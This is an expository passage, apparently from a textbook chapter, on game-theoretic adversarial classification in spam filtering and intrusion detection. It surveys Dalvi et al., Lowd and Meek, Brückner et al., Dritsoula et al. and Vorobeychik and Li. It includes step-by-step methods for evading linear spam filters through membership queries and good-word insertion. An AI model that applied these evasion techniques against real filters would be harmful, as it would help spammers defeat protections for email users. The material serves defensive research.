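A defender who knows the attacker's rule can work out which messages the spam will turn into. Dalvi and colleagues recompute how often each message x′ will occur in spam once the attacker has acted:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

The sum covers all the originals that the attacker would turn into x′, and x′ itself if the attacker would leave it unchanged. The other probabilities in the filter stay the same, because honest senders do not react and the total amount of spam does not change.

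Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all mail is spam and that a certain wording appears in 1% of honest mail and 0.1% of spam. The odds are ten to one that a message with this wording is honest, so the original filter delivers it. Now suppose the attacker gives this wording to another 9% of spam. It now appears in 9.1% of spam, so the odds are 9.1 to one that a message with this wording is spam, and the adapted filter blocks all such messages, including the honest ones. But the adapted filter can deliver other honest messages that the original filter blocked. If spammers always disguise a wording that the original filter blocked, only honest senders still use it, so the adapted filter can let it through.

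An enormous number of originals might have become x′. Dalvi and colleagues narrow them down by noting that an optimal disguise contains no unnecessary changes, since each change lowers the attacker's utility. Undoing any one change must therefore push the score back above the threshold, which rules out most candidates. In their experiments, counting only originals that differed from x′ by a single change worked well.

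The test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. One simulated spammer lost 1 point for each word added, another lost 0.1 for each character added, and a third lost 1 for each word replaced with a synonym. Since g was 20, the spammers could add or replace about 20 words, or add about 200 characters, before their losses reached g. The table shows the number of missed spam messages, with blocked legitimate messages in brackets, for the 10-point penalty.

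| Spammer's method | Original filter | Adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 (2) | not reported |
| Added words | 481 (2) | 93 (0) |
| Added characters | 477 (2) | 94 (0) |
| Synonyms | 408 (2) | 164 (1) |

The original filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all of the spam once the attacker added words, but the adapted filter missed only 93. Similarly, with a penalty of 1,000 points, missed spam rose from 165 to 481 under attack and fell to 164 with the adapted filter. Attacks using synonyms did less damage, but the defence also recovered less. In a second collection, where more than half the messages were spam, the attacks pushed the original filter's average payoff below zero.

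These results hold for a spammer who behaves exactly as the defender predicted. The simulated spammer uses the same algorithm, costs and g as the defender's calculation, and believes the original filter is still in place. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has complete knowledge and an optimal strategy but does not know the filter has changed.

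Small departures from the predicted behaviour could matter a lot. When every added word costs the same, several sets of words may tie for the lowest total cost, and the defender's calculation allows for only one of them. A spammer might do even better by disguising nothing. The formula assigns zero probability to any spam message that the original filter blocked and the attacker could profitably have disguised, so an adapted filter that followed it literally would deliver that message if it arrived unaltered. In the added-words test, this applies to all 387 spam messages that the original filter had caught. Blocking whatever either filter flags would prevent this, but it would also bring back the original filter's false positives.

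### Learning the classifier by queries

A spammer can seldom look up a filter's weights, but can open an account with the email provider, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) study attackers who learn this way. Each test is a membership query, which reveals only whether the filter blocks the message. The attacker starts with one blocked message, one delivered message and an ideal message, such as the wording that would sell the most. The attacker then tries to find the message closest to the ideal that gets through, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

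Lowd and Meek consider linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, as naive Bayes does. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Turn the blocked message into the delivered one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The feature that flipped it must have a non-zero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message lies almost exactly on the threshold.
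3. From there, move each of the other features until the verdict flips again. The distance shows how large the feature's weight is relative to the first one.
4. Go back to the ideal message and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

This avoids the knapsack problem because the attacker can make a change of any size. If the spammer in the earlier example could apply change a 1.5 times, the score would fall by exactly 3 at a cost of 7.5, which is less than the combined cost of a and b. Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired.

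Features that are either present or absent, like words, are harder for the attacker. Lowd and Meek show that even determining whether a given feature can ever affect the classifier's decision is NP-complete. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination is much like solving the knapsack problem.

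However, the attacker does not need to know every weight. If all changes cost the same, the attacker can start from the delivered message and keep undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still gets through. When no such step remains, the disguise has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If there were a disguise with fewer than half as many changes, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful changes in the current disguise, so the attacker could still make a replacement.

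Lowd and Meek tested this attack on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the attack on a naive Bayes filter typically needed 23 changes and 261,000 queries. With only the 1,000 most common words, it needed 34 changes but 25,000 queries. No disguise used more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, which is within the guaranteed factor of two. In 16% of the naive Bayes runs, though, the attack could not start because the attacker could not find a first feature that changed the filter's classification.

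A spammer with many messages to send wastes effort by searching anew for each one. In *Good Word Attacks*, Lowd and Meek instead look for lists of innocent words that would help almost any spam message get through. They compare naive Bayes with maximum entropy, which is also a linear filter but is trained directly to tell spam from legitimate mail. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of queries in brackets.

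| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found by longer testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it also had more words with large negative weights, so a spammer who found them needed very few to evade it. Accuracy on ordinary test data is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a filter is to evade.

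Queries also change the rule for when a disguise is worthwhile, because the spammer makes them once and then uses the results in every message. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Two providers running the same filter could therefore face different attacks, depending on how many accounts each protects.

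One possible defence is to make the filter's answers partly random, but this causes the filter to make more mistakes, and the attacker can repeat each test and average the results. Lowd and Meek had more success with retraining. Under the best-word attack, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam, but after retraining on disguised messages it blocked slightly more than it had originally. However, the test spam and the retraining spam used the same word list, so the experiment did not measure how quickly a spammer could find new words.

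More complicated classifiers do not necessarily give better protection. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the analysis to classifiers for which either the blocked or the delivered inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. For example, an intrusion detector might accept all traffic within a certain distance of a normal pattern. Reconstructing the boundary of such a set can take exponentially many queries, but the attacker needs only one input that gets through with little change from the one they would prefer to send. Nelson and colleagues keep upper and lower bounds on the smallest change needed and use queries to narrow the gap. When the size of a change is measured as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, this takes only polynomially many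 queries. They assume that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can submit any combination of values, which is easier for words in an email than for measurements of network traffic.

### Substituting one feature for another

The attacker's best disguise also depends on how the model penalizes changes. In Lowd and Meek's model, replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, since one word disappears and another appears, but the spammer loses almost nothing because the offer reads the same. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, therefore group features that serve the attacker equally well, such as synonyms or variant spellings like "clearance" and "claerance", and assign no penalty to swaps within a group. Dalvi and colleagues' synonym attacker was an earlier version of the idea, with a penalty of 1 per swap.

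Lower-cost substitutes make disguise worthwhile for attackers who would otherwise have given up. If a synonym had the same effect as change a but cost 1 instead of 5, the disguise in the earlier example would cost 5 instead of 9. Spammers with a g of 6, 7 or 8 would then use it. A defender who ignores substitution will therefore underestimate how many attackers disguise their messages and how extensively they can do so.

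Substitution also undermines the common practice of dropping features that add little accuracy. Designers often do this because a model with too many features can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. But if a filter looks for "money" and has dropped "cash", the spammer can switch words and the filter has nothing to detect. Li and Vorobeychik trained four types of classifier on the Enron email collection with between 5 and 1,000 features and simulated attacks on each. The classifiers generally needed more features to reach their lowest error under attack than without one. In their 2018 paper, they also formed the groups from words that differed by up to two, three or four letters, and the error rose as the groups grew.

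One remedy is to treat each group of words as a single feature that records whether a message contains any of them. Swapping "money" for "cash" then leaves the score unchanged. On the Enron data, this method often beat two filters designed with more elaborate game models, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. Merging words discards any difference in how spammers and honest senders use them, so it helps less the more the filter relied on those differences. Its value also depends on whether the defender has guessed the attacker's substitutes correctly.

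## Nash equilibrium when both sides choose at once

The adapted filter of Dalvi and colleagues is a best response to a spammer who still believes that the original filter is running. A spammer who realizes that the filter has changed will respond to the adapted one instead, the provider may anticipate that, and so on. The second-guessing can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, where each side's choice is already the best response to the other's. Brückner and colleagues worked out when a game between a classifier and the people who produce its data has exactly one equilibrium, and how to compute the classifier at that equilibrium. They call the model a static prediction game, where "static" means that both players choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other's choice.

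### When an equilibrium is worth playing

An equilibrium strategy is sure to be a best response only if the opponent plays the same equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues list four assumptions that make it reasonable to expect this:

1. Both players choose simultaneously.
2. Both know both cost functions and all the actions open to either side.
3. Both try to minimize their own costs.
4. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

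Spam only partly fits the assumption that each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. Providers keep the details of their filters secret, and spammers write templates that networks of hijacked computers later turn into individual messages, so a spammer may well choose a campaign without knowing the current filter. But a spammer with a test account can learn about the filter by sending queries, as in Lowd and Meek's attacks, and a Stackelberg model suits that case better. If the provider can observe each campaign and retrain, the contest looks more like a series of static games. *Prediction Games* (Brückner, 2012) doesn't let the players plan across rounds, because the game would be harder to solve and testing it would take several rounds against real spammers.

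The second assumption is harder to meet. A provider can guess that spammers want their messages delivered, but has little evidence of how much they lose by rewording them. Bayesian versions of the game replace the assumed knowledge with probabilities. The third assumption rules out saboteurs. Brückner and Scheffer warn in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009) that the equilibrium strategy can do worse than minimax against such an opponent.

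A small game with invented numbers shows why the fourth assumption matters. The lenient filter lets through some plain spam and most disguised spam. The strict filter stops all plain spam and most disguised spam, but it also blocks some legitimate mail. The provider's payoff is listed first.

| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | −2, 3 | −6, 2 |
| Strict filter | −3, 0 | −4, 1 |

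The lenient filter with plain spam is an equilibrium, and so is the strict filter with disguised spam. Both players prefer the first. But suppose the provider expects the first equilibrium and the spammer expects the second. The provider runs the lenient filter, the spammer disguises the spam, and the provider gets −6, which is worse than either equilibrium and worse than the −4 that minimax would have guaranteed. In the opposite mismatch, the spammer gets 0, which is also worse than either equilibrium. These mismatches can happen even when both players know all the payoffs and act rationally, because neither knows which equilibrium the other expects. Brückner and colleagues note that they can cause arbitrarily large losses for both sides.

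### The two cost functions

In the prediction game, the defender chooses a list of weights w, one for each feature of an email. The filter is linear and blocks an email if its score, w·x, is positive. The attacker starts from n training emails x₁ to xₙ and replaces each xᵢ with an altered version x′ᵢ. The altered emails stand for the way in which future mail will differ from past mail. The label yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for honest mail, and it stays the same. Each player minimizes a cost:

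- defender: Σ cᵢ L(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_D · ½‖w‖²
- attacker: Σ aᵢ M(w·x′ᵢ) + ρ_A · (1/n) Σ ½‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The first term in each line is the loss from the filter's decisions. L is large when the filter is wrong, and M is large when it blocks an email, whether spam or legitimate. The factors cᵢ and aᵢ weight each email by how much it matters to each player, and each set adds up to 1. For example, a provider could give business emails a high cᵢ.

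The second term is a regularizer, a penalty that keeps a player's choice moderate. The symbol ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The defender's penalty discourages large weights, which often reflect chance patterns in the training data. The attacker's penalty represents what the attacker loses by using disguise. The numbers ρ_D and ρ_A set how strong the two penalties are.

As in neural network training, L and M are smooth surrogate losses, L for the number of mistakes and M for the number of blocked emails. The theory also requires them to be convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards. Nash logistic regression therefore uses L(z, y) = log(1 + e^(−yz)) and M(z) = log(1 + e^z), where z is the score. A spam message with a score of 2 gives the provider a loss of 0.13 and the sender a loss of 2.13. At a score of −2, the provider's loss is 2.13 and the sender's is 0.13.

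This substitution changes the spammer's incentives. Under M, the spammer gains most from lowering a message's score by a point when the message is far above the threshold, even though a real filter would still block it. The spammer therefore puts effort into messages that have no chance of getting through, which the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model would leave alone.

The second version of the game, the Nash support vector machine, adapts the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier whose weights depend only on training examples near the threshold or on the wrong side of it. An ordinary SVM's loss has a sharp corner, so Brückner and colleagues replaced that loss with a smooth "trigonometric loss". The new loss is zero for emails safely on the correct side and grows in proportion to the score for those well on the wrong side, with a piece of a cosine curve joining the two parts.

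### Why an equilibrium exists

Unlike the first spam game in the opening section, which had no equilibrium in pure strategies, a prediction game lets the players make intermediate choices. Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one pure equilibrium exists under three conditions:

- The losses L and M are convex and smooth.
- Each penalty is strongly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere.
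- Each player's set of possible choices is convex, so that it has no gaps, and compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edges.

Under these conditions, each player has exactly one best response to any choice by the other, and the response shifts gradually as that choice changes. Brückner illustrates this with two players who each pick a number between 0 and 1. On a square with one player's number on each axis, one player's best responses form an unbroken curve from bottom to top and the other's form one from left to right, so the curves must cross. Each crossing is an equilibrium. In Brückner's drawing the curves cross three times, and one of the three equilibria leaves both players worse off than another.

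### When there is only one

A continuous version of the strict and lenient filters shows what rules out the extra crossings. Let the provider choose a strictness s and the spammer an amount of disguise d, both between 0 and 1, with these costs:

- provider: ½rs² − 2sd
- spammer: ½td² − 2sd

The formulas omit terms that depend only on the other player's choice because they do not affect best responses. r and t act as the regularization parameters. The term −2sd makes a stricter filter more worthwhile when there is more disguise, and vice versa.

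The provider's best response is s = 2d/r and the spammer's is d = 2s/t, each capped at 1. If r and t are both 1, each player chooses twice the other's level, up to the maximum. The game then has two equilibria, one with strictness and disguise both at 0 and one with both at 1. If r and t are both 3, each player chooses only two thirds of the other's level, so any escalation dies out and the only equilibrium is at zero.

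Brückner and colleagues rely on a general test that Rosen published in 1965. The test uses the slope of each player's cost with respect to that player's own choice. Together, these slopes form the pseudo-gradient, which here is (rs − 2d, td − 2s). The rates at which the slopes change form a matrix, the pseudo-Jacobian, whose rows here are (r, −2) and (−2, t). The diagonal entries describe how a player's own choice affects that player's slope, and the other entries describe how the opponent's choice affects it.

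A matrix J is positive definite if zᵀJz is positive for every nonzero vector z. The example's pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite exactly when rt is greater than 4. Rosen showed that a game has at most one equilibrium if its pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite at every pair of choices.

To prove that there is at most one equilibrium, let g be the pseudo-gradient and suppose that a and b are two different equilibria, each consisting of one choice per player. Neither player gains by moving from a towards b, so g(a)·(b − a) ≥ 0. Neither gains by moving from b towards a, so g(b)·(a − b) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (g(b) − g(a))·(b − a) ≤ 0. But a positive definite pseudo-Jacobian makes the left-hand side positive for any two different points, so a second equilibrium cannot exist.

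### What the conditions mean

Checking the pseudo-Jacobian of a real spam filter directly would be impractical, since it has a row for every weight and for every feature of every altered email. Brückner and colleagues derive three conditions on the cost functions that guarantee it is positive definite:

1. L and M have the same curvature (second derivative) at every score.
2. The product ρ_D · ρ_A exceeds a bound, which depends on the slopes of the losses and on how much importance the players attach to the same emails.
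3. Either both players attach the same importance to each email, or the cost of altering one email does not depend on changes to the others.

The squared distance in the attacker's cost satisfies the third condition. The logistic losses satisfy the first. For honest mail L and M are identical, and for spam they differ by exactly z, a straight line with no curvature. What remains is the second condition, which for Nash logistic regression becomes

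ρ_D · ρ_A ≥ n Σ cᵢaᵢ.

If all emails matter equally, each cᵢ and aᵢ is 1/n, the sum is 1/n, and the product of ρ_D and ρ_A must be at least 1 (strictly greater than 1 for the Nash SVM). The defender therefore needs a ρ_D of at least 1/8 when ρ_A is 8, and at least 1/2 when ρ_A is 2. The less an attacker is penalized for changes, the more strongly the defender must regularize. Brückner and colleagues find this reasonable, because a filter should not fit its training data closely if those data are a poor guide to future emails.

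The bound is this high because of honest mail, which the provider and the sender both want delivered. The slopes of L and M then have the same sign, and their sum can approach 2. With spam, the slopes have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the absolute value of their sum never exceeds 1.

The condition on curvature limits the model more. Brückner and colleagues call it a crucial restriction, because the equilibrium may not be unique if the two cost functions differ arbitrarily. The players' interests can still diverge through the factors cᵢ and aᵢ and the penalties. But once the provider has chosen its loss, the condition fixes much of the shape of the spammer's loss, and there is no obvious reason in the spam business for the two to match.

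Brückner and Scheffer had claimed a more general result in 2009. It required only smooth, convex losses, one rising with the score and the other falling, and strictly convex penalties, with no minimum amount of regularization. Kanzow, who then joined them for the 2012 paper, found a flaw in the proof. The proof split the pseudo-Jacobian into two matrices and argued from the signs of their eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it preserves. Positive eigenvalues guarantee that a matrix is positive definite only if it is symmetric, and the pseudo-Jacobian generally is not.

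Two matrices with only positive eigenvalues can have a sum with a negative eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) has 1 as its only eigenvalue, and so does the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1). Their sum has rows (2, 4) and (4, 2), and one of its eigenvalues is −2. The flaw leaves the 2009 claim unproved, and the 2012 theorem that replaces it covers fewer games.

### Finding the equilibrium

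Brückner and colleagues offer two methods. The first, inexact line search, measures how far a pair of choices is from equilibrium by adding up how much each player could reduce its loss by switching alone. This total is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Each round computes both players' best responses to the current pair and moves both choices towards them, trying a full step first and shortening it until the total falls by enough. The method usually needs few rounds, but each one involves solving several optimization problems.

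The second method, extragradient descent, avoids those inner problems. Both players take a trial step that would lower their own costs. The computer then calculates the slopes at the trial point and uses them to take the real step from the original position. The trial step helps because each player's move changes the other's slopes, so players who follow only the current slopes can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Each round is quick, but the method often needs several thousand rounds. The experiments did not show which method is faster.

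To test whether the bound on regularization matters in practice, Brückner and colleagues ran both methods from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. All runs reached the same equilibrium when the parameters met the bound, and also when their product was up to four times too small. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. The bound is sufficient but stricter than necessary, at least for these emails.

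### Tests on spam

Brückner and colleagues ran their experiments on four collections of 75,000 to 170,000 emails each: one from an email service provider, one from mailing lists, one of private mail and the public TREC 2007 collection. They measured performance by the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks, and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

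One test was designed so that the attacker played the equilibrium. The defender trained on 200 spam and 200 honest emails, and the attacker computed its equilibrium alterations on a separate sample of the same size. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions.

| Collection | Ordinary logistic regression, no attack | Ordinary, under attack | Nash logistic regression, no attack | Nash, under attack |
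|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter scores higher under attack on every collection, but it sometimes loses more without an attack than it gains under one. On the service provider's mail, it gains 0.013 under attack and loses 0.033 without one. If the overall score were an average of the two situations, weighted by how often each occurs, the Nash filter would be worth using only if the attack occurred more than about 72% of the time. On the mailing lists, the figure is about 14%. The Nash SVM loses less on the service provider's mail, scoring 0.939 with or without the attack, while the ordinary SVM falls from 0.955 to 0.928 under attack.

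In a second test, based on how real mail changed over time, Brückner and colleagues trained filters on the oldest emails in each collection and tested them on 20 successive batches of later mail. They also included Invar-SVM, a minimax filter trained against the worst possible deletion of up to 25 words from each spam message. The table shows the number of batches, out of 80, in which the filter on the left did significantly better, followed by the number in which it did significantly worse.

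| | Ordinary SVM | Ordinary logistic regression | Invar-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 57, 8 | 59, 5 | 57, 5 |
| Nash SVM | 65, 2 | 71, 2 | 57, 3 |
| Invar-SVM | 20, 30 | 29, 19 | – |

The new loss function does not explain the Nash SVM's success, because an SVM with the same loss but no attacker never did significantly better than the ordinary SVM and did worse in 53 batches. Invar-SVM did worse than the ordinary SVM more often than it did better, which supports the complaint that minimax is too pessimistic. These results do not prove that spammers were playing the equilibrium, because mail also changes for other reasons. On TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, all the filters performed similarly.

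Brückner and Scheffer had earlier tested whether the non-zero-sum payoffs themselves make a difference. When the two losses were opposites and only the penalties differed, the equilibrium was also the minimax solution of a zero-sum game built from both players' costs. The original game was therefore equivalent to a zero-sum game, like that of Dritsoula and colleagues. A filter computed from its equilibrium did as well on private mail as the Nash filter with separate losses, and slightly better on public mail.

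They then added a cost that only the provider bore, for storing every email it failed to identify as spam, proportional to the size of the file. The Nash filter needed less storage than the others for almost any given share of honest mail delivered. Ordinary filters trained with the same storage costs also improved, but by less.

The Nash filters take much longer to train, up to 150 times as long as the corresponding ordinary filter when line search is used. Their advantage was greatest with small and medium-sized training sets and shrank as Brückner and colleagues increased the number of training emails from 50 to 3,200. A provider with plenty of recent, labelled mail may therefore get most of the benefit by training an ordinary filter on more of it.

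### Where the model fits badly

The equilibrium depends on ρ_A, the weight of the attacker's cost of disguise. The model assumes that both players know each other's costs, but a defender has no good way to estimate ρ_A. Brückner and colleagues tried to choose ρ_A and ρ_D using mail that was newer than the training data but older than the test data. This worked for ρ_D, but changing ρ_A had almost no effect on results for this held-out mail, even though it did affect results for the later test mail. They set ρ_A to 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM, the settings that had generally done best on the held-out mail across many values of ρ_D. They concluded that estimating ρ_A would require labelled mail from the future or some independent knowledge of the spammers.

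Merging all senders into one player is also questionable. Brückner defends it by arguing that senders don't conflict with one another, since they all want their emails delivered. Lowd's toy filter is a counterexample, because after the spammer's trick, the retrained filter sent an honest letter to the spam folder. The merged player does leave honest mail mostly unchanged. In the Nash logistic regression equilibrium for the service provider's mail, it added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and deleted 31.2, but added only 0.7 words to each honest email and deleted 1.0.

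An email either contains a word or does not, but the theory requires a convex set of choices, so the attacker may also insert a fraction of a word, such as 0.4. This simplification removes the knapsack problem but gives the attacker options that no real spammer has. Brückner and colleagues expect the resulting filter to be too defensive, though less so than a worst-case filter.

Attackers who do not play the equilibrium are a more serious problem. Rota Bulò and colleagues tested the Nash SVM against an attacker who knew the filter's weights and could make a limited number of changes. They measured how many attacks each filter caught while blocking 1% of legitimate inputs. The Nash SVM was more robust than an ordinary SVM at telling handwritten digits apart, but no more robust on TREC 2007 spam or malicious PDF files. On the spam, its weights were less evenly spread than those of the more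 robust filters, so the attacker could do more damage by changing a few words. The test broke the assumption of simultaneous choice because the attacker saw the filter before responding. A spammer who could query the filter enough times would also break it.

Rota Bulò and colleagues also question whether a unique equilibrium is worth guaranteeing. Raising ρ_A to meet the bound weakens the simulated attacker, and raising ρ_D restricts the filter. Either change may leave a looser boundary around legitimate inputs, which makes evasion easier. The guarantee can also fail if the filter adds a constant to its score without penalizing that constant, as a standard SVM does. They kept the standard SVM for their own game, so its equilibrium is not guaranteed to be unique.

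## Randomised classifiers and mixed equilibria

A provider choosing between two finished filters cannot make the gradual adjustments that give a prediction game its pure equilibrium. The game may then have no pair of fixed choices that both sides would keep, but every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

### A game without a pure equilibrium

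Suppose a provider runs a lenient or a strict filter, and an attacker either attacks or stays away. The strict filter stops attacks but inconveniences honest users. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists the provider's first.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Strict filter | 1, −1 | 2, 0 |

If the filter is lenient, the attacker attacks. The provider then prefers the strict filter, which deters the attacker. With no attacks, the provider goes back to the lenient filter, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

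A player is willing to randomize only between actions with the same expected payoff. Let q be the probability that the provider uses the strict filter. The attacker's expected payoff is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q from attacking and 0 from staying away, so the attacker is indifferent when q = 1/2. Let a be the probability of an attack. The provider's expected payoff is 3(1 − a) from the lenient filter and a + 2(1 − a) = 2 − a from the strict one. These are equal when a = 1/2, and the provider's expected payoff is then 1.5. An attack probability of 1/2 can describe one attacker who tosses a coin or a population of attackers, half of whom attack.

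Each player's equilibrium mixture depends on the other player's payoffs. If the attacker lost 3 instead of 1 when an attack failed, the expected payoff from attacking would be 1 − 4q, and the provider would need the strict filter only a quarter of the time. But the attack rate would stay at one half, and the provider's expected payoff would stay at 1.5. This result assumes that both sides choose at once. A provider who could commit to a mixture in advance would benefit from the heavier penalty.

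The mixture is also riskier for the provider than always running the strict filter, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1. Under the mixture, the attacker is indifferent and loses nothing by attacking every time, in which case the provider's average payoff would be only 0.5.

### Mixing over thresholds

A real classifier has far more than two settings. The intrusion-detection game of Dritsoula and colleagues allows every possible classifier and still has a simple solution. In the payoffs given earlier, the attacker earns R(v) for a behaviour v and loses a fixed penalty c_d if flagged, and the defender also loses F(c) from false alarms. Let c_fa be the loss from one false alarm, p the fraction of users who are attackers, and P_N(v) the probability that a normal user shows behaviour v. Then F(c) is c_fa · (1 − p)/p times the share of normal users flagged, where (1 − p)/p is the number of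 normal users per attacker.

The defender's mixture affects these payoffs only through the probability that it flags each behaviour. At an equilibrium, this probability never falls as the attacker's reward from the behaviour rises, provided that each behaviour sometimes occurs among normal users. If attackers use two behaviours, both must give them the same expected payoff, so the defender must flag the more rewarding one more often. Flagging a behaviour that attackers never use causes only false alarms, so the defender never flags it.

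A mixture of thresholds on the reward can produce any such pattern, because a low threshold flags everything a higher one does and more. The defender therefore loses nothing by considering only thresholds. With 20 possible behaviours, there are 1,048,576 classifiers but only 21 thresholds, including the one that flags nobody.

Number the rewards from lowest to highest as r₁, r₂ and so on. Except at the ends of the range that the players use, the equilibrium probabilities are:

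- defender sets the threshold at rᵢ: (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c_d
- attacker chooses reward rᵢ: (1 − p)/p · c_fa/c_d · P_N(rᵢ)

As an invented example, suppose users access a valuable server between one and four times a day, and an attacker's reward equals the number of accesses. One user in five is an attacker, the penalty c_d is 4 and the false-alarm penalty is 2. The multiplier in the attacker's formula is then 4 × 2/4 = 2. Attackers therefore choose the most rewarding behaviours twice as often as normal users do, starting with the highest reward and moving down until the probabilities add up to 1.

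| Accesses | Normal users | Attackers | Chance of a flag | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 2 |

A quarter of the time, the defender flags users with three or more accesses. Another quarter of the time it flags only those with four, and otherwise it flags nobody. Attackers do equally well with two, three or four accesses. Among 1,000 users, 40 attackers and 80 normal users make four accesses. Flagging them all would gain 40 × 4 = 160 and lose 80 × 2 = 160, so the defender is indifferent, as a mixed equilibrium requires. Flagging users with two accesses would gain 320 and lose 480, so the defender never flags them.

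If attackers can see and respond to a fixed classifier, the defender's best choice is to flag only users with four accesses. Attackers then switch to three accesses, and the defender's payoff per attacker is −3.8, compared with −2.8 under the mixture.

Dritsoula and colleagues prove that thresholds are sufficient, but other classifiers can also appear in an equilibrium. In this case, the defender could flag exactly four accesses half the time and exactly three a quarter of the time. More importantly, the thresholds apply to the attacker's reward rather than to a score fitted to past data. They point out that a classifier with a fixed shape, such as logistic regression, is suboptimal if the reward has a different shape, however well the classifier is trained. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also concludes that the defender should choose randomly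 among thresholds, and finds that this small set of classifiers makes the defender's learning problem easier.

In a larger example, Dritsoula and colleagues let users access the server up to 100 times, with normal users averaging 20. The penalty is 120, a false alarm reduces the defender's payoff by 140, and one user in five is an attacker. Each threshold inside the range has a probability of 1/120. The formulas imply that attackers make at least 23 accesses and that the defender flags a user with 50 accesses only about 23% of the time (27/120). At equilibrium, almost no normal users or attackers reach 50 accesses, so the defender gains nothing by flagging more often. In practice, a defender could flag every such user with almost no false alarms, so the exact equilibrium probabilities matter little at these extremes.

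Dritsoula and colleagues also simulated a defender who starts measuring a second feature, the share of a user's connections that fail. The defender gained most while attackers did not know about the new feature. Once they knew, the defender still did better than with one feature, but most of the gain disappeared.

### When drawing beats the better classifier

The thresholds in that game are all designed specifically for it. A defender who already has two classifiers, one more accurate than the other, has to decide whether it is worth sometimes using the less accurate one. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) analyses a defender who draws one of two classifiers at random for each input.

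If the defender can efficiently learn a classifier from labelled examples, the attacker can learn it too, by applying the same method to the classifier's outputs. Randomizing between two classifiers makes the attacker's copy imperfect. If the two disagree on a fraction Δ of inputs, and the defender uses one with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, even the best copy is wrong on a fraction Δ · min(q, 1 − q) of inputs.

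How much this helps depends on the attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts one input that is sure to evade one of the two classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li assume that it also evades the other with probability 1 − Δ. If the attacker targets the classifier that the defender draws with probability q, the attack succeeds with probability

q + (1 − q)(1 − Δ) = 1 − (1 − q)Δ.

The attacker targets whichever classifier is more likely to be running, so the defender does best by running each with equal probability (q = 1/2), regardless of which is more accurate. The attacker's success rate is then 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the fraction of inputs on which the classifiers disagree. If they disagree on 20% of inputs, randomising lowers the success rate from 100% to 90%.

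This gain shrinks as the classifiers become more accurate. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so a targeted attack succeeds at least 95% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li do not recommend choosing bad classifiers to increase disagreement. In tests on the Enron emails, they trained two filters on separate halves of the features. Choosing between them at random made them harder to copy when there were few training emails, but with more emails the filters became more similar and the advantage shrank.

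In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker alters a broad class of inputs without picking out the ones most likely to get through. The damage then depends little on which classifier is running, so the defender should usually run the more accurate one all the time. If the less accurate classifier is much harder to manipulate, however, using it half the time can be better because this can draw attacks towards it. Vorobeychik and Li consider spam closer to an indiscriminate attack and spear phishing, which aims at particular people, closer to a targeted one.

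### Distributions over weights

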